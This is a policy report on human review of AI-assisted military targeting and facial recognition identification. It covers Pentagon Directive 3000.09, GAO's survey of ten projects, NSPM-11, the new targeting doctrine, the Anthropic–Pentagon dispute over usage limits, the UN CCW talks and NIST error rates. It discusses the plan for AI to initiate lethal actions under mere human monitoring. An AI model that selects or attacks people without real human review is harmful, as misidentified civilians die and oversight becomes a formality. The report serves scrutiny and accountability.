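If engineers build the same program into an armed drone, the drone has to meet the directive's testing and interface rules, because the directive lists identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator and prioritising them as functions of semi-autonomous weapons. The drone still doesn't need senior approval as long as an operator selects each target. A wrongly flagged person's level of protection therefore depends on where the software runs, even though the error could kill him in either case.

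*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The definition would then cover software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions.

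Extending senior approval to every such program would be slow, because software changes far more often than a missile does. It would be easier to extend only the clauses on testing, interfaces and operator training. Those clauses deal with the errors that matter here, and a program manager could apply them without waiting for approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

For now, recommendation software falls under the department's general AI guidance. The department's five ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI. They also require that staff can audit an AI system's methods and data sources, and that operators can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A memorandum of May 2021 added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, covering areas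 including oversight, verification and monitoring.

### How ten projects applied the general guidance

In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the department was carrying out this guidance. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including one on automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report, gives the results. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

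EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a stronger version of the second result, in which four officials reported that *no* requirement for their project matched the tenets. The difference matters because a project with some matching requirements is better off than one with none.

The uncertainty about monitoring is worrying because, without monitoring, a unit may not notice that conditions have changed since the tests until it has detained or attacked the wrong person. It is not alarming that six officials had identified risks, since every identification system carries operational risks. The four teams that had identified none may not have looked hard enough.

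The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the policy changes of 2026. GAO warned that the ten projects it covered can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. Some of the projects were at an early stage. Every team had taken at least one step on oversight.

The guidance is also weak. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". The division that helps the rest of the Pentagon apply them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council in which officials could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete. A commander who sets up a review of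 face matches shouldn't count on a central office to notice a rising error rate, so his own unit will have to record errors.

### The 2024 rules on biometrics

For about 19 months, US agencies also had rules that dealt with biometrics directly. A framework published alongside President Joe Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* classed the real-time tracking or identification of people solely by biometrics, for military or police action, as a high-impact use. Agencies could do this only if they assessed the risks, tested the system in realistic conditions, trained its operators and arranged human oversight. The framework also barred agencies from inferring a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometrics alone.

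The framework also barred agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs unless they warned readers clearly enough for them to recognise this. The rule did not stop a commander from acting on such a report, but he would know from the warning that he might be the first human to question its contents. The framework was stricter about using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack. It required rigorous testing of the AI and oversight by trained people who took responsibility for the result.

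The word "solely" made the biometric rule easy to avoid. Suppose a camera matches a man's face to a watchlist and his phone is in the same district as the wanted man's last known address. The phone's location adds almost no evidence, since thousands of phones are in that district, but an official could say the identification no longer rested solely on biometrics. A better rule would have required other evidence that could have exposed a false match.

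### Memorandum 11 and the overdue update

President Donald Trump ended this arrangement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which on any natural reading includes the framework. An investigator should therefore apply the 2024 rules on biometrics to a detention from March 2026 but not to one from July.

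Memorandum 11 orders faster adoption of AI. It keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and requires agencies to test AI systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable. But it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An agency could meet that definition by correcting a false match after soldiers had acted on it. The memorandum's public text does not require a human to examine an identification before anyone acts on it.

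The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That can work when commanders learn of their errors, but it works badly for mistaken identity, because the person best able to prove the mistake may be dead or detained without access to the file.

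The memorandum also gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews after that. One week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn of the risks of a rapid update (Gallego 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

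The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version, so nobody outside the government can say whether a new one exists or what it requires. The department publishes unclassified directives on its Directives Division website, which is the first place to check when setting up a review. A 2023 law also requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it. Some of the new rules may stay secret even then, because Memorandum 11 provides for a classified annex.

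### From approving actions to monitoring them

While the directive awaited its update, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how the armed forces choose targets. It did so in April 2026 without an announcement. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News obtained it, and NDTV carries the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

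The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

Moving from initiating actions to monitoring them would be a large change for a reviewer. When a human has to initiate the action, a doubtful match can wait until he decides, but when the AI initiates it, the action goes ahead even if he is busy, absent or undecided. If he needs 40 seconds to compare two photographs and the system acts after 30, he can stop only the errors he notices before he finishes comparing them. A monitor's value depends on how long he has, how many actions he watches at once and how easily he can stop one.

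The doctrine says that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. It tells forces not to over-rely on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix warns that automation can't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whichever tools they use.

It also suggests that AI could quickly corroborate target data by comparing it across several platforms. But agreement between platforms is weak evidence if their data comes from the same source. Some targeting experts hope instead for automatic checks against outside information. For example, software could compare a target with a public map and send any discrepancy to a human.

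The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement describes present practice, so it doesn't contradict a doctrine about the future. The Pentagon did not say which decisions count as critical, and placing a suspect on a target list might not be one of them. It also did not say what the human must know before deciding.

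Meanwhile the department is building an organisation to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the new command to reach initial capability.

### Can a supplier insist on a human decision?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, tried to secure a human role through the terms on which it supplied its technology. The Pentagon used Anthropic's tools on classified networks, including for operations in Iran. The two sides fell out because Anthropic insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force, and that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons".

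The Pentagon's position had hardened in January 2026, when Hegseth's new AI strategy redefined responsible AI. According to GAO, the term now means using models free of any usage policy that might limit lawful military applications. In June, Memorandum 11 went further by telling agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that many see this as a response to Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon had become a legal battle by then.

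The government has a good argument. Elected leaders and the officers under them, unlike a private company, answer for the use of force. A supplier could also misjudge a situation it knows little about, and a tool that stops working during an operation could get soldiers killed.

The developer often knows better than the buyer where its system fails. When a developer limits how its system can be used because the system is unreliable, the limit is also a technical warning, like a manufacturer's refusal to certify an aircraft for icy weather. The Pentagon's own directive requires weapons to work reliably before anyone fields them, so the Pentagon and the developer should in principle agree on the need for reliability, but they disagree about who decides when the system is good enough.

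Even a contract on Anthropic's terms would have given limited protection against mistaken identity, because an officer can make the final decision without looking at the evidence. To guarantee that the officer checks the identification, the contract would have to specify what evidence to examine, and a supplier without access to classified records would struggle to verify compliance.

### What an approval button proves

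In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. In many cases, she said, the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.

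Her argument affects what counts as evidence of a review. A log showing that an officer pressed "approve" at 14:03 doesn't prove that he controlled the decision. To establish that, an investigator would need to know what was on his screen, how long he had, whether he could have refused, and ideally whether he had ever refused before. Mysyshyn wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system. A test in a quiet room with one match an hour is a poor guide to how operators will perform on a night with 200.

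Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued for focusing on whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in the place where a force uses it, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, rather than on its degree of autonomy. He said that statistical systems can give very different outputs after small changes in the input, and that it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex one made a recommendation.

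Before relying on a facial recognition match, a reviewer could run another frame from the same video, taken a second later. If the score drops sharply, the match depended on some accident of light or angle. A stable score is less conclusive, because a lookalike will resemble the wanted man equally well in both frames. Scoring systems are harder to test this way, since their inputs may be months of phone records. For anyone to repeat the calculation later, the unit would have to save the data, the software version and the score at the time of the decision.

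Chapa's questions and Mysyshyn's complement each other. To catch errors reliably, a reviewer needs to know how the system tends to fail and have enough time to use that knowledge, which three seconds doesn't allow.

The commission opened the hearing with a case that involved no AI. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An object detector would have correctly reported a machine gun, but it would not have checked for panic, which Ellison was close enough to see. A reviewer watching a drone feed from another country may have the same authority as Ellison but could not have seen the man's face.

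Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned the commission against blaming AI for every error, since it can also help verify intelligence and spot changes in imagery. He asked to what extent the Pentagon checks whether its thousands of strikes hit their intended targets. Without data from such checks, neither the critics nor the Pentagon can show how often human approval prevents a mistake. An Inspector General's review in May had already found that the department's system for tracking civilian harm was losing staff and funding.

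### What Congress has asked for

US statutes mostly require the Pentagon to report to Congress. Besides giving notice of changes to Directive 3000.09, it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. It must also notify Congress of any waiver of senior approval. These requirements use the directive's definitions, so they mostly don't cover software that only recommends targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the hearing that the Pentagon also state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. That would cover recommendation software too, provided units record when they use it.

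The defence authorisation bill for 2027 could add to these rules. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* summarises the section, listing a separate budget line, dedicated career fields and authority over operational testing, but no duty to have a human review targets or matches. The testing authority could matter to reviewers if the command used it to measure how people and software perform together.

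Section 917 is one part of a very long bill, and other parts may deal with human review. Its future is also uncertain. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that congressional backing for the new command was in doubt. To find out whether Congress has made human review compulsory, a reader would need to search the final act, including its provisions on intelligence and procurement, which could easily contain a rule on recommendation software.

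## What other governments, UN negotiators and campaigners require

The Pentagon adopted "appropriate levels of human judgment" as its standard in November 2012. A few months later, in 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, urged the British government to commit to a rival standard, "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group included the word "meaningful" because a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him controls very little. Diplomats have argued ever since about whether some version of the phrase should become law.

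### From a campaign phrase to a UN text

Most of the argument takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. One protocol prohibited blinding lasers before armies used them widely, a precedent that the ICRC cites for autonomous weapons. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

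In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's "critical functions" (selecting and attacking targets). A clear majority of states wanted negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018), but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed them. The CCW's 2021 Review Conference also failed to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel.

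From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons looked for a compromise on lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 2025 the group had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

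The new phrase did not end the dispute. When the group met in March 2026, several states pressed for binding language requiring such judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). That week, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a feminist peace organisation that follows the talks.

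### What turns on the word "control"

The main question, which the group's chair put to delegations in 2025, is whether people can exercise judgement and control before the weapon selects and attacks its target, or must do so while it is doing so (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

An officer might launch a drone that carries the face template of a wanted commander. Before launch, he decides that the commander is a lawful target, chooses a quiet stretch of road, sets a high match threshold and limits the flight to an hour. These steps make a false match less likely, and they are enough if the rule requires only judgement beforehand. If the rule requires control during the flight, someone must also be able to see the face the drone has found and call off the attack, because otherwise nobody could catch a false match.

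Governments that build autonomous weapons want to keep the first arrangement open. At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Israel's delegate objected to "human judgment and control" as a single concept because readers might assume it means ongoing human control over the system. In practice, she said, people may exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The United Kingdom's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force applies, and that a narrow focus on one moment could miss the others.

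The Red Cross's delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but agreed that it does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest. This requirement is still demanding for face matches, because the most important effect of such an attack is who dies. Even if an officer chose the road carefully, he doesn't control that effect if he can't say how likely the drone is to pick a stranger.

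### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on the last night of the session. It requires "control and human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons to ensure that states comply with the law, and lists measures for achieving this. Putting "control" first was a concession to Israel, the United Kingdom and others who wanted to separate the two ideas. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but accepted the change, Canada on the condition that the text still gave people a role in deciding how much control a situation needs.

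According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye put on record before the adoption that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. A state that holds this view could use the face-seeking drone and consider itself in line with the text.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report also lost references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and names Russia and the United States among those responsible. The ICRC had called the last four essential just weeks earlier. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute".

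Traceability is probably the worst loss for anyone who has to judge a review afterwards, because it would have required a way to trace an output to its origins. According to the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, the text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement helps before an attack, but it doesn't oblige a force to be able to explain later why the software picked a particular person.

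Human Rights Watch and the chair also describe the text's legal scope differently. Human Rights Watch says the states narrowed it from all international law to humanitarian law. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which appears broader because human rights law can also apply during a war. A lawyer relying on the text can check its exact words in document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists as the final report.

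The text is not binding, however it is interpreted. France reminded the other delegations that it was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one.

### Does it reach software that only recommends?

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (December 2025 draft) almost certainly doesn't cover a program that ranks suspected fighters on an office computer. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention, and the chair's explanation of the final wording still defines them by those three functions. The program can identify and perhaps select people, but it can't engage them. A unit could therefore attack every person the program names, after a glance at each, without using a weapon that the text covers.

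The limit depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers built it for. A drone with an automatic attack mode would seem to fall under the definition even if its crew normally approve each target. Anyone assessing such a drone should check what modes it has before considering how the crew use it.

A drone sent after one named man is a difficult case under this text, as it is under Directive 3000.09. The text treats a "specific group of targets" separately, and the chair explained that this means a grouping determined by the people behind the attack, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system picks the members, the weapon stays within the definition. The chair's explanation doesn't settle whether the definition covers a drone that searches for a single stored face.

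Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by AWS* that the definition should depend on how the operator and the system divide the work. He breaks the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and establishing which individual it is. The duty applies to the actual person or object that the force is about to engage. On that view, the officer who approved the wanted man's name has legally characterised that man, but nobody has yet verified the person in front of the drone.

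The UN has a separate track for discussing AI that supports targeting decisions. It held informal exchanges on the wider military use of AI in Geneva in June 2026, but these produced no rules.

### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

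The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

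The number of states that support new rules depends on the measure. In September, 76 states, including 70 CCW members with a vote, backed a move to negotiations. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating an instrument. At the Review Conference, nearly 100 states pushed for a binding treaty. In the CCW, however, a single state can block agreement regardless of how many others support it.

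Campaigners have long suggested negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions agreed treaties that way, and Human Rights Watch proposed the same for autonomous weapons in 2021. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the governments that resist one now would be free not to join.

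### How the named positions differ

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes the clearest rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile otherwise represents people. A stored face is such a profile, so the rule would ban face-seeking drones however accurate their software was. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

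A second ICRC clause would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by noon, and a weapon that recognises only the bus can't detect the change. The same reasoning applies to a car targeted because a wanted man was seen driving it. Neither clause would affect a soldier who receives a face match and then decides for himself whether to shoot.

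The British rules are less strict about weapons but cover more software. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its general principles apply to all defence AI. They require clear human responsibility for a system and its outcomes, and users who understand its outputs appropriately. A British reviewer who sees only the word "match" could argue that the system fails the second requirement. The policy doesn't specify how much time reviewers must have or what evidence they must see.

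NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, call for appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility, traceability, and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Switching off a faulty face search protects people it would have flagged later, but it can't help someone a patrol has already shot.

China told the CCW in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons narrowly. To qualify, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once it had started, among other things, which few armies would want. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria technologically and logically implausible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's approach maintains human control as a rhetorical commitment but leaves ample room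 for interpretation. In September 2026 China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept.

Russia also says it supports human control. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that such control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. If each state sets its own standard, an outside investigator would struggle to show that any review had fallen short of it.

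States have also adopted non-binding declarations on military AI. The "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. A US-led political declaration of 2023 asks states to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The Paris declaration of 2025 rejects weapons that make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control. Human Rights Watch objects that these texts speak only of "responsibility" and may obscure states' existing duties. Reviewers can at least use the clause on automation bias, by asking to see the training records.

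| Position | What it asks of people | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people? | Does it cover software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Control a weapon's effects in each attack | Yes | Not in its CCW proposals |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate involvement, responsibility, understanding | No | Yes, through general principles |
| NATO | Judgement and care, responsibility, ability to switch off | No | Yes, through general principles |
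| China | Human control, loosely defined | Only on the use of a narrow class | Not in its CCW position |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | No | Not in its CCW position |
| Summit declarations | Appropriate involvement, training | No | Yes, but without binding force |

### The call for a moratorium

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, made the most far-reaching demand on recommendation software. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on states using AI, including generative AI, "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also calls on states to disclose at once how AI contributes to their use of force.

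The moratorium would end when states had met four conditions:

- Systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unreliable or inappropriate data, or on data gathered in breach of human rights or other international law.
- People keep meaningful control over every military AI system, at a speed and scale that their minds can cope with.
- Nobody automates life-and-death decisions in practice while a human formally approves them, and each decision to use force is deliberate and informed.
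- All systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about their use and effects.

The second condition is the easiest to turn into a working rule. If a proper check of one name takes 30 minutes, a unit with four reviewers who each work eight hours can check 64 names a day. If the software produces 200 names a day, the unit has to raise the threshold, hire more reviewers or leave some names unused. The unit can calculate this before the first attack.

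Other conditions are harder to apply. Human Rights Watch sets no error rate at which a system becomes reliable and names no body to decide when a state may resume use. The phrase "as the basis" is also ambiguous. It plainly covers a list of suspects generated by software, but it is less clear whether it covers a face match that only confirms the identity of a man analysts were already watching for other reasons. A government that adopted the moratorium would have to settle this immediately, because such confirmation is one of the better uses of facial recognition.

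Human Rights Watch bases its case on three problems: forces adopt systems before testing them properly, attacks happen too fast for careful precautions, and users defer to outputs they can't examine. The argument about speed is the most original legally. The law requires only feasible precautions, and fewer are feasible under time pressure. But Human Rights Watch argues that a force that creates this pressure itself, by choosing a faster method, shouldn't be able to use it as an excuse. Its example of the trend towards faster targeting is Project ASGARD, a British prototype tested in Estonia in 2025, whose promoters said it could shorten the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

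### What such limits would cost

Opponents answer that slow decisions also kill people. At the September talks, Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human could hardly intervene meaningfully.

This is a good objection to a rule that requires continuous control of every weapon. It does little to defend autonomous attacks on people, because air-defence guns shoot at missiles and the Red Cross's ban would not cover them. It also does not show that a planner needs to approve a suspected fighter's name in 20 seconds when the attack is due the next evening. Human Rights Watch's argument about self-imposed time pressure applies well to the planner, but much less well when the enemy sets the pace, for instance when software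 has just found a rocket launcher whose crew will fire again in two minutes.

Russia's delegate raised accuracy instead, saying that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm, but he gave no figures. The same claim is more plausible for facial recognition. If software can tell a wanted man from his neighbour better than soldiers with a photograph can, a moratorium would return the task to soldiers, who make more mistakes. Some innocent people would die as a result, and nobody would attribute their deaths to the moratorium.

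Whether this would happen depends on error rates in the field, which neither side has published. A force could still measure them during a moratorium by running the software alongside its ordinary procedures, forbidding anyone to act on the software's results, and later comparing both sets of results with what it learned about each person. This would take up some of its analysts' time. The force would also forgo some attacks that the software would have made possible, and commanders will reasonably ask how long that would last.

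### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, propose "meaningful human command" as the standard. They argue that the debate should not centre on the operator. In their view, meaningful human control assumes simple machines that people manage in detail, but the human role shifts from control to command as robots become more autonomous and each person handles more of them.

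The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. For the Australian Defence Force, command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over parts of what subordinates do. Many Western forces practise "mission command", which has Prussian roots. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve the outcome. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this approach to machines where it fits, but they concede that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts.

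In an identification system, the officer who reviews matches has superiors who choose the watchlist, the match threshold and the number of names he has to check in a shift. The proposed standard follows the chain of command, so unlike operator control, it would make those superiors answer for their choices. They can also correct a bad threshold for thousands of searches at once.

Individual matches could go unchecked. A commander may accept a threshold at which three of every 100 matches are wrong, and he can take responsibility for that decision without knowing which three people are innocent. If his orders don't require anyone to compare the photographs, a shopkeeper can be misidentified without anyone having reviewed the match.

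Mission command also relies on subordinates who notice when the situation no longer fits the order. A sergeant who sees that the wanted man is carrying a child can infer that his commander would want him to wait, whereas face-matching software registers only the face. Soldiers trust each other because they have shown they can do the task, so a machine would have to perform well in tests under similar conditions before they could trust it. The commander can apply both standards by setting the threshold and also ordering a named person to examine every match before an attack.

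### What the public will accept

Diplomats and campaigners often appeal to public unease about "killer robots". *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how far that unease extends. For the study, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 across China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Each set of three included one use in which the AI supported a human's decision, one in which it acted with a human in the loop, and one in which it acted autonomously.

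Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions mainly opposed that use and did not reject military AI in general. Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, possibly because they thought their country couldn't risk falling behind.

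The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people therefore covers the use the public likes least. The moratorium that Human Rights Watch wants would be harder to win public support for, because it also covers software that leaves the decision to a human, which respondents were more willing to accept. They may have assumed that the human really decides. The six uses in the survey differ in how much the machine does but not in how well the human checks it, so the survey doesn't show whether people would still approve if the human only confirmed that the target was male.

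## Testing the system and calculating how many people it will wrongly flag

Facial recognition can be more than 99% accurate when people pose for both photographs, facing the camera in even light. Reported error rates reach 20% or more when the person is moving or the background is cluttered. Zwanenburg therefore distinguishes a system's accuracy (how often its output is correct) from its robustness (whether it performs as well in the field as in the laboratory). A force can look up accuracy in published results, but it has to test robustness itself, with its own cameras in the place where it will use them.

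### Testing with the right camera and the right faces

Grother calls the conditions under which an algorithm works its "capture envelope". It limits head angle, light, expression, blur, resolution and anything that covers the face. One example on his slides allows the head to turn or nod by only five degrees and tilt sideways by eight. A man who looks at the ground as he walks past a camera on a mast is far outside those limits.

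Outside its operating envelope, the software misses more people and can also produce more false positives. In one of Grother's examples, an algorithm gives two different people a high similarity score in a comparison involving a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels. Turning the head to the side raises both kinds of error. Tiny faces, such as those from a drone camera, may come back as strong matches, but a force can easily guard against this by setting a minimum face size and rejecting anything smaller before the search starts.

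A field test can copy the method in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Testers search for people who are in the database and count how often the system fails to return the right entry at or above the threshold. Then they search for people who are not in the database and count how often the system returns any entry. A demonstration in which a vendor picks a volunteer out of a crowd covers only the first kind of search.

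Testers should choose the stored photographs as carefully as the new ones. If half the watchlist consists of faces cropped from social media, a test against passport portraits will overstate the system's accuracy. Testers should also repeat the searches at the hours when the checkpoint will operate.

The volunteers should resemble the people the force will scan. When NIST measures false positives in one-to-one comparisons, it pairs people of the same sex, similar age and similar ethnicity, because any algorithm can tell a young man from an old woman. Testing the system on soldiers from the home barracks against a foreign watchlist would make it look far better than it is. Soldiers from a local partner force would be more suitable, but most of them are young men, so the test would still show little about how the system performs on women or older people.

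Testers also need a lot of volunteers. If 300 unlisted people pass the camera and the system flags none of them, the testers can be about 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 person in 100. To be equally confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 people and still no wrong flags. NIST suggests running the operational system offline, in bulk, to get enough searches.

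### The newest NIST results

In good conditions, the best software now makes few mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives NIST's figures up to March 2026. The leading algorithm missed about 1 in 500 correct matches between police arrest photographs when set to allow one false match per million comparisons. In searches of a database of 1.6 million arrest photographs, the best algorithm in 2025 wrongly flagged about 1 in 300 people who were not in the database and missed about 1 in 2,000 who were.

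IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, reports that its latest entry in NIST's tests made over 40% fewer errors when matching visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry.

Grother also tested facial recognition on himself by putting his 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, when given pictures of him in shadow, in full profile and from 17 years later. They did worse with a few pictures, one of which left him outside the top 50 candidates. Facial recognition is therefore no longer limited to passport photographs. But because Grother was in the database, his searches tested only whether the algorithms would miss him, not how often they would wrongly flag people who aren't in it.

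Performance still drops when people don't pose. The Federation of American Scientists puts the miss rate at about 1 in 30 when kiosk photographs are compared against visa pictures, roughly 18 times the rate for arrest photographs. Travellers at a kiosk stand close to the camera and usually cooperate, unlike suspects in a moving crowd.

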